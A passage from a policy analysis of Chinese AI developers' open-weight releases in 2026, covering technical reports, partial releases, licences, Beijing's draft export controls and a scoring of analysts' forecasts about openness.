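Weights let other people use a model, while a technical report helps them build the next one, so a company that mainly feared imitation might keep publishing weights but stop explaining how it made them. The main details to look for in a report are the amount and sources of training data, the computing power used, and the reinforcement learning method.

DeepSeek set a high standard with its reports on V3 and R1, which covered the training cost and the reinforcement-learning stages. It also published a report on V4.1 Flash the day the model launched. The report is 51 pages long, according to a September 2026 post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR. It has long sections on the model's architecture, which cut the fast memory needed for each token of earlier text to 890 bytes, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needed. DeepSeek linked this more efficient architecture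 to lower API prices, so it was sharing commercially valuable information with its competitors.

DeepSeek was less open about its decision to retire V4 Pro. It cited tests by several parties that favoured V4.1 Flash, but according to the forum post, this claim appeared only in the announcement and API documents, without the test data, so outsiders couldn't check it.

Moonshot has also kept publishing reports. The Kimi K2.5 paper came out in February 2026, shortly after the weights. Moonshot released K3's report on the same day as its weights, along with software for training and serving large models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists code that speeds up attention calculations, a library that helps chips exchange data in mixture-of-experts models, and tools for running many AI agents.

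Alibaba disclosed much less about its first open Max model. When *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* appeared in August 2026, Alibaba had not published a technical report or disclosed the training data or methods. Qwen's later model card describes the architecture in detail, including its 92 layers and 512 experts, but does not state the amount of training data. It lists a blog post as the work to cite.

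Qwen3.8-Max's training compute can't be estimated even roughly, because the number of training tokens is unknown. The usual rule estimates compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* puts that model's additional pretraining at about 15 trillion tokens. If K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, as K2.6 does, that stage took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3.8-Max, with 95 billion active parameters, would have taken about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ if trained on 40 trillion.

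Documentation is incomplete even for the better-documented models. Moonshot AI's launch post for K3.1 Pro mentions "substantially larger post-training compute" and reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, but it is too vague for another laboratory to reproduce the training.

The AI Track's *MiniMax M2.7 Goes Open-Weight for Agentic Coding and Office Work* found that MiniMax had disclosed little about M2.7's training and evaluation data. None of these developers appears to have published its training data, so we can't use the absence of that data to tell which companies are about to close their models.

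A missing report also may not be a reliable early warning, because companies don't always stop publishing reports before they stop releasing weights. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 but described the model in a detailed paper. It first withheld its flagship model's size and training details with GPT-4 in 2023.

### Partial releases

The simplest partial release is a small model published in place of a large one, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.6. Qwen's GitHub page lists open Qwen3.6 models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, while the previous generation included one with 397 billion. Comparing the largest open model in each generation reveals this kind of withholding, but counting open models can miss it, because a developer can publish many small ones.

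Qwen3.8-Max is a clearer example of a flagship released without some of its features. The downloadable version handles only text, always reasons before it answers and lacks the official built-in tools. Vision was a strength of the hosted model, which ranked second on Arena.ai's Vision Arena, a comparison of models on image tasks. The hosted version accepts a million tokens of context by default and the download accepts 262,144, but users can extend the download's limit to about 1.01 million.

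Anyone can confirm without running the model that its vision component is missing. vLLM's hosting guide, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, notes that the configuration file has no vision section. Other developers included vision in their large models. K3 and V4.1 Flash both accept images, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the K3.1 Pro download as multimodal. Alibaba had no general objection to releasing vision models, since it published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with image input.

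A developer can also withhold the base model, the version before post-training. Other laboratories find it useful because they can train it in reasoning and behaviour themselves, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. The Qwen3.8-Max download contains the post-trained model, and there is no sign of a separate base version. An observer can check for one by looking for a second set of weights labelled "base" and reading which training stages the model card lists.

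Reduced precision is easy to mistake for withholding. Developers can store weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but may lose some accuracy. All Things How's *Kimi K2.6* reports that K2.6 uses four bits per weight. At that precision, a trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes at 16 bits. Moonshot designed the model to run in this format, so the small file isn't evidence that the company kept a better copy. Offering a more precise version only through its API would be a form of withholding. Running the same tests on the API and the download could reveal such a difference.

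Moonshot did keep back a version of K3.1 Pro that was stronger in one area. Constantin reported that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the stronger version's improvement over K3. Outsiders know about the stronger version only because Moonshot disclosed it.

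Moonshot gave up little by doing this, since the released model remained close to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. This approach also lets developers publish a model they might otherwise consider too dangerous. MiniMax plans a restricted Cyber edition of M4 for similar reasons.

### Whether restrictions lead to closed models

No developer in the main cases has moved from free models to restricted ones and then to hosted-only ones, as we would expect if restrictions were a stage on the way to closure.

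| Restriction | What the developer did next |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7: no commercial use without permission | Published M3 with looser terms |
| Kimi K3: large hosts need an agreement | Published K3.1 Pro |
| Qwen3.6: only smaller models open | Kept Qwen3.7-Max hosted-only, then published Qwen3.8-Max |
| Qwen3.8-Max: custom licence, no vision, no report at release | Kept Qwen4-Max hosted-only so far |
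| Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking-related training data removed | No new flagship yet |

The Qwen3.8-Max licence comes closest to being a useful warning sign, because it combined several restrictions and Alibaba released a closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, three months later. But Alibaba had kept its earlier Max models closed, which was a better reason than the licence to expect a closed Qwen4-Max.

MiniMax and Moonshot provide better evidence that developers can restrict a model's licence instead of withholding its weights. By Lee's account, MiniMax considered not publishing M2.7, and it then published another model on easier terms. There is no comparable account of Moonshot's internal debate, but the K3 licence lets the company demand a share from the larger hosts, which reduces the commercial pressure to withhold the weights.

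That arrangement works only if hosts sign agreements and the payments are worth having. If hosts ignored the licence, or moved to DeepSeek's models because those are free to host, Moonshot would again have to choose between releasing K3's successors for free and keeping them private. Lee warned in the M2.7 discussion that a backlash against an imperfect licence would help the colleagues who had opposed any release.

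If a company has published all its flagships, a tighter licence should therefore raise the estimated chance of a closed flagship only slightly, if at all. Limiting downloads to approved customers would be a stronger warning, because the weights would no longer be public.

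## Chinese government controls as a warning sign

A developer's past releases and model licences are a poor guide to what the Chinese government will let it publish. For most of the time since R1, evidence of the government's plans came from unnamed sources, speeches and controls on related matters such as foreign takeovers. That evidence became much more definite on 16 October 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding large AI models to the export catalogue, China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft covers the largest Chinese models, but open-source releases would receive licences automatically.

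### Travel limits and talks with developers

The earliest reported controls were travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, which the press described after R1. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) appeared alongside a report that China was expanding travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. Such curbs protect knowledge that isn't in the weights, such as how to build the next model. DeepSeek has released the weights of every flagship model since the first of those reports, so travel limits are weak evidence that a ban on publishing will follow.

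Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials had spent the past month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to three people familiar with the matter. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings. Two of the sources said the discussions covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The scope was still unsettled, and the limits might apply only to future models.

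Chinese legal experts had proposed a more specific scheme at a roundtable in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models private or restrict them to domestic use. This is the clearest public description of what a state ban on open flagship models might look like, though the experts weren't setting policy.

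Later events support the Reuters report that controls on models were coming. In October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that officials had begun preparing the draft catalogue in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. The meetings Reuters described were probably part of that process. But the draft did not restrict overseas access through apps and APIs, and two of the three companies named in the story still released the weights of their next flagships. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max 37 days after the story, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after 52 days.

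The government had also been trying to stop AI companies from moving abroad. Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus confirmed that it would stay independent. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, 荣 (2026) argues that the case helped push the government towards the new export controls. If so, the government was originally worried mainly about foreign buyers getting exclusive control of Chinese technology. Open weights pose a different problem, because everyone gets them, including Chinese companies.

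### Xi Jinping's speech

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, disagreed. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he pointed out that openness was only the first of four views Xi offered on AI development. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech ended with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" was also a weaker commitment than it sounded. It dates to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, where it referred to sharing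 technology more broadly.

Webster concluded that the government wanted both openness and control and hadn't yet decided how to balance them. The speech is therefore weak evidence for either outcome. It would have been more informative if Xi hadn't mentioned openness, because that would have broken with the government's usual language. The release of K3's weights ten days later is better evidence of policy at the time, since the government could have stopped it.

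### The registration duty

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the export catalogue in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement No. 48. The announcement also creates a temporary duty to register exports of the technologies in the draft. The draft had no legal force when it appeared, but the registration duty took effect the same day.

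The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November. There is no sign that they had adopted it by early December. The registration duty continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

An exporter must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property
- licenses technology from China for use abroad
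- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology
- exports it in some other way that MOFCOM has said requires registration

Companies must also register exports they began before 16 October but hadn't finished. The form covers the exporter, recipient, destination, technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal.

These questions suit a sale to a foreign company better than a public download, which has no single recipient and no price. The announcement's list of cases doesn't mention publishing weights, but an open licence does allow people abroad to use technology from China. MiniMax evidently thought the duty applied, because it registered models for open release.

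Registration differs from approval because the announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds on which MOFCOM could refuse. In a statement carried by Phoenix News (2026), MOFCOM said the purpose was to learn about demand for exports, improve its management of them and guard against potential risks. Even under registration, MOFCOM has a chance to object to any release it learns of in advance.

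### What the draft would control

The draft adds 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Fourteen of the 40 would go on the prohibited list, which bars export, and the other 26 would go on the restricted list, which allows export with a licence.

A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, which 荣 sets out:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
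2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities are among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also prohibit the export of models that provide a service after training on China's "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". Both are categories of sensitive data in Chinese law, and core data is the more sensitive. According to Yuyuan Tantian's post, these data rules apply to models of any size.

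Agents have their own entry. An agent system would qualify as restricted if, for example, it chose correctly from at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time and succeeded as often when combining three or more of them. Agents that meet the performance standard would be prohibited if they were mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A flagship model designed to work as an agent might therefore fall under both the agent rules and those for large models.

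MOFCOM's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Xinhua reported how the ministry would apply it to the main ways of offering a model abroad:

| How the developer offers a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
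| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Controlled |
| New open-source release | Controlled, with an automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. The exclusion for public technology covers models that people can already download, while a developer with a new model would rely on the automatic licence. The business news site Caixin (财新网) made the same distinction in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). MOFCOM said the automatic process lets companies export more or less as soon as they report.

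The draft treats hosted services slightly better than open weights, since a developer can sell API access to a restricted model without an export licence. For now the difference is a small amount of paperwork. But if the government stopped issuing automatic licences, developers could withhold the weights and still earn money from foreign customers. A ban on releasing flagship weights would cost companies much less revenue than a ban on all foreign use, so they would have less reason to resist it.

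### Applying the tests to current models

The parameter test is the easiest to apply, and it covers most of the largest recent models. 荣 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 as above the threshold. 荣 is counting total parameters, since Qwen3.8-Max has only 95 billion active ones. By that count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and MiniMax M4 are also above the threshold.

| Model | Total parameters | At least 2 trillion? | Effect of the draft |
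|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Outside the controls, because the weights are public |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | Yes | Automatic licence needed if the catalogue takes effect before the weights come out |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Downloadable version outside the controls |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Hosted access unaffected; automatic licence needed to publish |
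| Ernie 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Yes | Hosted access unaffected; automatic licence needed to publish |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6–1.7 trillion | No | Would meet only the top-ten test, but the weights are public |
| GLM-5.3 | About 750 billion | No | Could meet only the top-ten test, but the weights are public |

The exclusion covers what a developer has published, so it may not cover everything in the developer's hosted service. Alibaba kept the vision component of Qwen3.8-Max out of the download. To install the full model in a foreign customer's data centre, it would probably need a licence for the unpublished part.

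The compute test is much harder to meet. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 95 billion active parameters, such as Qwen3.8-Max, reaches the threshold only after this many training tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

That is about 12 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max on 40 trillion tokens, the model reached about 23% of the threshold. A model trained on that many tokens would need about 417 billion active parameters to reach the threshold, more than four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max has.

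Reinforcement learning adds to the total. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. A model the size of Qwen3.8-Max that had already trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 100 trillion more in reinforcement learning to reach 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders can't rule out that much training, but the parameter test will probably matter more for the next generation of Chinese models.

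A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one. GLM-5.3, for example, matched K3 with fewer parameters. The top-ten test would still restrict a small model that performs well enough. 荣 puts DeepSeek V4 Pro in the top ten, so it would be restricted despite its size if its weights weren't already public.

It is unclear which ranking the government would use, and the choice could change which models qualify. Xinhua placed K3 third in the world in July, while its successor, K3.1 Pro, came 13th on Agent Arena. A developer also can't know in advance where a model will rank, because that depends on what competitors release. If the top ten can include several versions of the same American model, fewer Chinese models will qualify.

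The data rules will be the hardest for outsiders to check. Because the training data is unpublished, nobody outside could test an official finding that a model had used core data. Such a finding would also have more serious consequences, because an automatic licence would not obviously help a model on the prohibited list. There is no sign that the government has classified any current flagship this way.

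### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian's post of 22 October. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reported that neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

MiniMax confirmed its part the next day. It said in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing, reported in 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026), that it had completed the registration needed to open-source and license abroad several models it had recently released or expected to release. A company's statement to investors is better evidence than a post from a state-affiliated account, and this one shows that MOFCOM accepts registrations before a model comes out. MiniMax didn't name the models, but they may have included M4, which it launched six weeks later.

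The English reports made the process sound more like approval than the Chinese post did. ChinaTechNews quoted a translation in which the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and its headline called them "cleared". The Chinese post says they had gone through registration and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, but doesn't mention the government granting them any rights. The difference matters for forecasts because a government that already approved each release would be closer to refusing one.

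It is unclear whether other developers registered their later releases. The most important case is Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which was well above the draft's size limit. Moonshot published its weights on schedule, 19 days after the duty began. If Moonshot registered the model, the process caused no visible delay. If it didn't, MOFCOM either thought registration unnecessary or chose not to enforce it publicly. Neither possibility suggests that the government was trying to stop large open releases that autumn.

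Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights on 16 November, one day after comments on the new controls closed. The timing is weak evidence that the controls were the reason, because Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a larger model, less than two weeks earlier, and Alibaba had released closed Max models before.

### A formality or a switch

The announcement could be a formality that leaves open releases alone, or it could let the government stop them later. Much of the evidence so far fits the first reading. MOFCOM said that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that its support for international business hadn't changed. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and described the latest revision as routine. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted some of the AI entries since the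 first draft and taken up many of the companies' concerns.

The account also argued that openness improves safety. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, it said, but testing one for safety is much less demanding, so far more people can look for dangers when models are open than when a few companies hold all the advanced ones. A government that accepted this argument would be reluctant to end open releases. But the account is only affiliated with a state broadcaster, and it was defending a policy that had alarmed investors and foreign users.

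The case for the second reading depends on what the government could do with the new rules. Webster noted that Chinese officials could already stop a company from publishing a model. The catalogue would give them a routine way to do it, with written thresholds, a form and a ministry in charge. It would also make a ban easier to enforce, because the size test would apply to only a few companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax.

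MOFCOM has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops, for example by removing technologies that are no longer advanced. Such removals would loosen the controls over time. A fixed limit of 2 trillion parameters will cover more models as they grow, so developers will need such adjustments just to keep the controls from tightening. But the ministry could also add technologies, lower a threshold or narrow the automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, said the draft could let Chinese companies keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight.

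The government might also want the power to stop open releases so that it can use it in bargaining. 荣 describes the export list as leverage in international negotiations on AI. A threat to withhold future open models could be useful against countries whose companies depend on them, though it would be weaker than a threat to stop exporting a physical product, because customers could keep using the models they had already downloaded. The draft already offers extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in some technology exchanges. This seems inconsistent with Yuyuan Tantian's claim that China, unlike the United States, doesn't sort countries into groups, and the government could later use membership to decide who gets access.

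The two readings are compatible, since a procedure can be a formality for years before anyone uses it to refuse a release. The draft is still some evidence against a ban in the near future. If the government had planned to stop open flagship releases within months, it would have had little reason to promise them automatic licences, and breaking that promise quickly would make companies less willing to trust the next one. But the draft also makes a ban easier to impose, and so somewhat more likely over a longer period.

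### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster wrote in August, before the announcement, but the risks he discussed are a good guide to when the government might use its new powers. He doubted that a crackdown would come from fear that open models could threaten Communist Party rule by helping dissidents evade censorship, though people often raise this risk. Anyone trying to reach a large audience on Chinese platforms has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, whether or not an AI model wrote the message. Developers also build some political restrictions into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

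Webster considered cyberattacks a more plausible reason for government controls. Attackers could download a strong Chinese model and use it against Chinese companies or the government. In August he thought this risk hadn't yet changed Beijing's position, and he cited an American and British government assessment that the best recent Chinese models still lagged significantly in offensive hacking.

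That reassurance soon weakened, because GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on one hacking test and K3.1 Pro far outscored K3 on another. Reuters had already reported in July that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos. The October draft then put using AI to generate malicious code on the prohibited list and using it to help find software flaws on the restricted list. It isn't clear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that was very good at either. If they applied the prohibited entry to such a model, the automatic licence for open-source releases might not cover it.

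Developers have some control over this risk. For example, Moonshot cut some of K3.1 Pro's training data, and MiniMax plans a restricted Cyber edition. If such measures work, the government could leave the main open models unrestricted. A serious attack on China that investigators traced to an open Chinese model would give the government a much stronger reason to act than another rise in test scores.

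The government would also give up the benefits of open models. Webster lists wide use of Chinese technology, goodwill abroad, and attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Free models also put pressure on American companies' prices while Washington is restricting China's access to chips. These benefits would shrink if Chinese developers had enough chips to serve users worldwide themselves, or if foreign governments banned their models.

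### Signs to watch

Changes to the rules or to a particular release would be more informative than another speech about openness and security.

| Sign | Where it would appear | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or refused registration | Stock exchange filings, missed release dates | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week |
| Narrower automatic licence | Final text of the catalogue, later MOFCOM notices | The draft covers open-source AI in general |
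| Flagship open only inside China | Download conditions and licence | No known case |
| Large models moved to the prohibited list | Item codes in the catalogue | Prohibited only if trained on core data |

If the government refused to allow a release, the public might never find out. MiniMax and Z.ai are listed in Hong Kong, so they have a reason to tell investors if they can't release an important model. 荣 expects Moonshot to list there in the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek has no duty to tell investors yet, and a company that depends on official goodwill may prefer to blame a delay on testing. A missed release date would be the most useful evidence. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have each taken about two weeks or less to publish a flagship's weights since July, so a wait of a month or more would be unusual, especially if the developer had named a date and then mentioned regulatory procedures.

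The final catalogue will be easier to check. If it keeps the draft's broad automatic licence for open-source AI, the formality reading will become more likely. A size limit on the licence, or an exception for models in the global top ten, would directly affect flagships but not most open releases. The number of open models Chinese companies publish would then be a poor measure of the change, because they would keep releasing small ones.

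Each item in the catalogue has a code that shows its status. According to the July 2025 version, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the code has two digits for the year, two for the industry, two for the item's place in the sequence, and a letter. J means prohibited and X means restricted. The draft's entry for agents, 266505X, is therefore a restricted item from 2026. If the entry for large models changed from X to J, their developers could no longer simply apply for a licence.

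A flagship model that people could download only in China would match the strictest level of the legal experts' proposal, and it would still count as withheld because people elsewhere couldn't download the weights. Blocking downloads from abroad wouldn't achieve much, since one person in China could copy the file and post it elsewhere. The government would probably have to limit downloads to vetted organisations and punish leaks. The reported discussion of making leaks a national security offence therefore deserves attention, because a domestic-only release would depend on such a penalty, while it would matter little for a model that everyone could download.

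## Scoring analysts' forecasts made since DeepSeek-R1

Analysts were predicting an end to China's open releases long before Beijing drafted any controls on them. The two best-known predictions, one about DeepSeek and one about the whole industry, have both failed so far. Many others can't be scored, because they have no deadline or because no plausible outcome would count against them.

### How to score a forecast

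Almost none of the forecasters gave a probability, so the Brier score is no help here. A verdict in words has to do instead, and it takes five steps:

1. Find the original statement and its date.
2. Separate the prediction from the description of the present and from the reasons.
3. Write down the deadline.
4. Name the observable event that would settle it.
5. Look up the outcome and give a verdict.

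A forecast counts as right or wrong once the event has happened or the deadline has passed. It is partly right if some of its claims came true and others did not, and open if it could still go either way. It is too vague to score if two fair-minded people reading the same record could disagree about whether it came true.

A forecast's date can matter a great deal. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) lists predictions by Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes the newsletter. A summary, bayesiansapien's *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* (2026), is dated 16 April. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April and DeepSeek published V4 on 24 April, so Lambert was writing before both releases, when the outlook for open models was at its worst.

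State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* is a good example of how to define the observable event. Its forecast is about American companies, but its rules are more careful than those of any forecast about Chinese developers. It predicted that a major laboratory would return to opening frontier models to win over the US administration. A release, or a commitment to one, would count only if the laboratory explicitly justified it in terms of American competitiveness or policy. The forecast also ruled out OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which came before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier.

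The most common problem in scoring these forecasts is that they lack a deadline. A claim that something "is happening" can fairly be tested against the following six months. A claim that it could happen "as soon as later this year" is harder to score, because it gives the earliest time the event might start but no date after which the forecast would count as wrong.

### Ball's "12 months, max"

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted in early 2025 that DeepSeek would keep opening its frontier models for "12 months, max". Mowshowitz based a Manifold market on the forecast and quoted two sentences of it there, without a date or reasons. The exact date doesn't affect the verdict, because the market opened in March 2025 and Ball's 12 months had therefore run out by 23 March 2026 at the latest.

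On that day the forecast still looked plausible. DeepSeek's last flagship had been V3.2 in December, and nobody outside the company knew whether the next one would be open. But the forecast was wrong. DeepSeek published V4 with its weights 32 days later and has published three more flagships since.

Ball was predicting a change in what DeepSeek would do with its best models. One could argue that V4 doesn't count against his forecast, because it was months behind the best American models and DeepSeek therefore no longer had any "frontier" models to open. But that reading would turn a forecast about DeepSeek's release decisions into one about the quality of its models.

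A better defence is that Ball was right about the pressure on DeepSeek and wrong only about how soon it would take effect. In July 2026 Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* agreed, arguing that strong open models cut the profits of closed laboratories, which then have less to invest in the next generation. A Chinese developer that publishes its best model also undercuts its own paid service, which should hurt more as its training spending grows. Without Ball's reasons, we can only guess whether he had this in mind in 2025.

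Some arithmetic shows how much of the forecast this defence can save. Ball gave no probability, but "max" suggests something like 90% confidence. If the risk of a stop was the same every month, a 90% chance of one within 12 months implies a monthly risk of 1 − 0.1^(1/12), or about 17.5%. The chance that DeepSeek would still be publishing in early December 2026, a little over 20 months later, was then:

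0.1^(20.4/12) ≈ 2%

Suppose instead that the same pressure works more slowly, with a 50% chance of a stop within five years. The chance that DeepSeek would still be publishing is then 0.5^(20.4/60), or about 79%. The record is therefore about 40 times as likely under the slow version as under the fast one, which is strong evidence against Ball's date. The record hardly counts against the slow version, but it doesn't support it either, because DeepSeek would almost certainly have the same record if it had never meant to stop.

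The limited support comes instead from DeepSeek now having outside investors to satisfy and a policy under which it could decide to withhold a model's weights.

### ChinaTalk's "going closed source"

ChinaTalk published *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* in April 2026, the week after Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus. The article contains observations, a prediction and an argument about money, some of which have held up better than others.

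The article's observations were mostly accurate. Alibaba and Z.ai had just launched closed models, and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 was closed too. The article also cited two closed video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, which are weak evidence about language models. Its description of Tencent's flagship Hunyuan models as closed was out of date within a few weeks, when a reader commenting on ChinaTalk listed an open preview of Hunyuan 3 among the releases since the article. In July, Lambert and Brand said in the podcast *Open models recap* that Tencent had put a Hunyuan model of about 250 billion parameters under the Apache licence. Tencent's earlier custom licences had barred users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

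ChinaTalk wrongly predicted that the industry was turning closed and would stay that way for business reasons. It thought a spectacular DeepSeek V4 was a remote possibility, and that even this wouldn't change the other laboratories' position. V4 arrived within three weeks and was good but not spectacular, yet the other laboratories kept publishing weights. Of the ten flagships with known launch dates from mid-April to early October 2026, nine had open weights within 90 days. Including Qwen3.7-Max, whose launch date is less certain, makes it nine of 11. In September, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) still described China's top models as mostly open.

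In fairness, ChinaTalk expected some companies to keep attracting attention with open models that "aren't quite at the Chinese frontier", and it never said that open releases would cease. Most of the year's releases might fit that description, but Kimi K3 doesn't, because it was the best Chinese model when Moonshot released it.

ChinaTalk's forecast has matched events more closely since November. The article expected the best Chinese model to be closed and the open ones to be slightly behind. That is roughly the situation now if Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says, but the model's test results are mixed.

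The article's strongest argument was about money. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, whose $20 million had helped Alibaba get started, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but barely begun to fund laboratories. ChinaTalk concluded that small open models could help Chinese companies find customers abroad but would never pay for a one-gigawatt data centre.

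All of this shows that the companies needed money, but not that closing their models was the best way to get it. Even the article remarked that it is easier to create buzz with an open model than with a closed one nobody wants to pay for. According to the same reader, Moonshot instead raised its API prices by 58% in the week it published K2.6. The reader concluded that ChinaTalk had been "right about the incentives" and "wrong about the outcome", which seems fair. MiniMax and Moonshot later responded to the same pressure with licences that charge commercial hosts.

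Investors were also more willing to put in money than ChinaTalk expected. Peng reported that DeepSeek had raised more than $12 billion by October without withholding the weights of any flagship model. Costs may also have been lower than expected. Moonshot said that K3's design and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, so reaching a given level of ability would take roughly 40% as much computing power.

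### Lambert's changing forecasts

Lambert made several predictions about openness in nine months, not all in the same direction. In November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he expected Z.ai, Meituan or Ant Group's Ling team to join DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as leading names in open models the following year. He hedged with "potentially", but he named the candidates, which made the forecast easy to check. It was right, because Z.ai joined the leading names with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

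By April 2026 Lambert was more pessimistic. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicted that fewer and fewer companies would be willing to release fully open models near the frontier. It also predicted that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) would all show signs of financial trouble "in the coming years" if they kept their strategy, and that their models would fall behind the best open ones in general usefulness. Lambert expected a group of companies to eventually share the cost of open models, each paying perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of what a frontier model costs.

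He was a little more specific in his list of bets from the same month. He predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money "as soon as later this year", and that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. If the trouble began in the second half of 2026, the effects should appear between October 2026 and September 2027, so the forecast is still open. The share prices of MiniMax and Z.ai had fallen sharply by the time Lambert and Brand recorded their podcast in July, which slightly supports the forecast, but DeepSeek's fundraising is stronger evidence against it.

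Lambert's forecast of ever fewer companies is also unresolved, since he allowed years for it to become obvious. So far the number has risen, with Alibaba and Meituan publishing very large models that summer. In July, Lambert ranked Moonshot third and Z.ai fifth among the world's developers by their best models. He also said he had expected the gap between closed and open models to grow with the cost of training, but the opposite seemed to be happening.

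After K3 and Alibaba's promise to open Qwen3.8, Interconnects wrote that Chinese companies might be "leaning further into" their open strategy. This was partly right. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all published another flagship, but Alibaba closed its next one four months later.

Lambert's explanation for the releases has held up better than either forecast. He argued that most Chinese laboratories have the same basic aim as Anthropic or OpenAI, and published their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. If he is right, a developer will lose interest in releasing its weights once it can get those things in other ways. Alibaba, whose large cloud business brings in customers, would be likely to stop sooner than a start-up that few foreign customers have heard of.

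### Forecasts about Beijing

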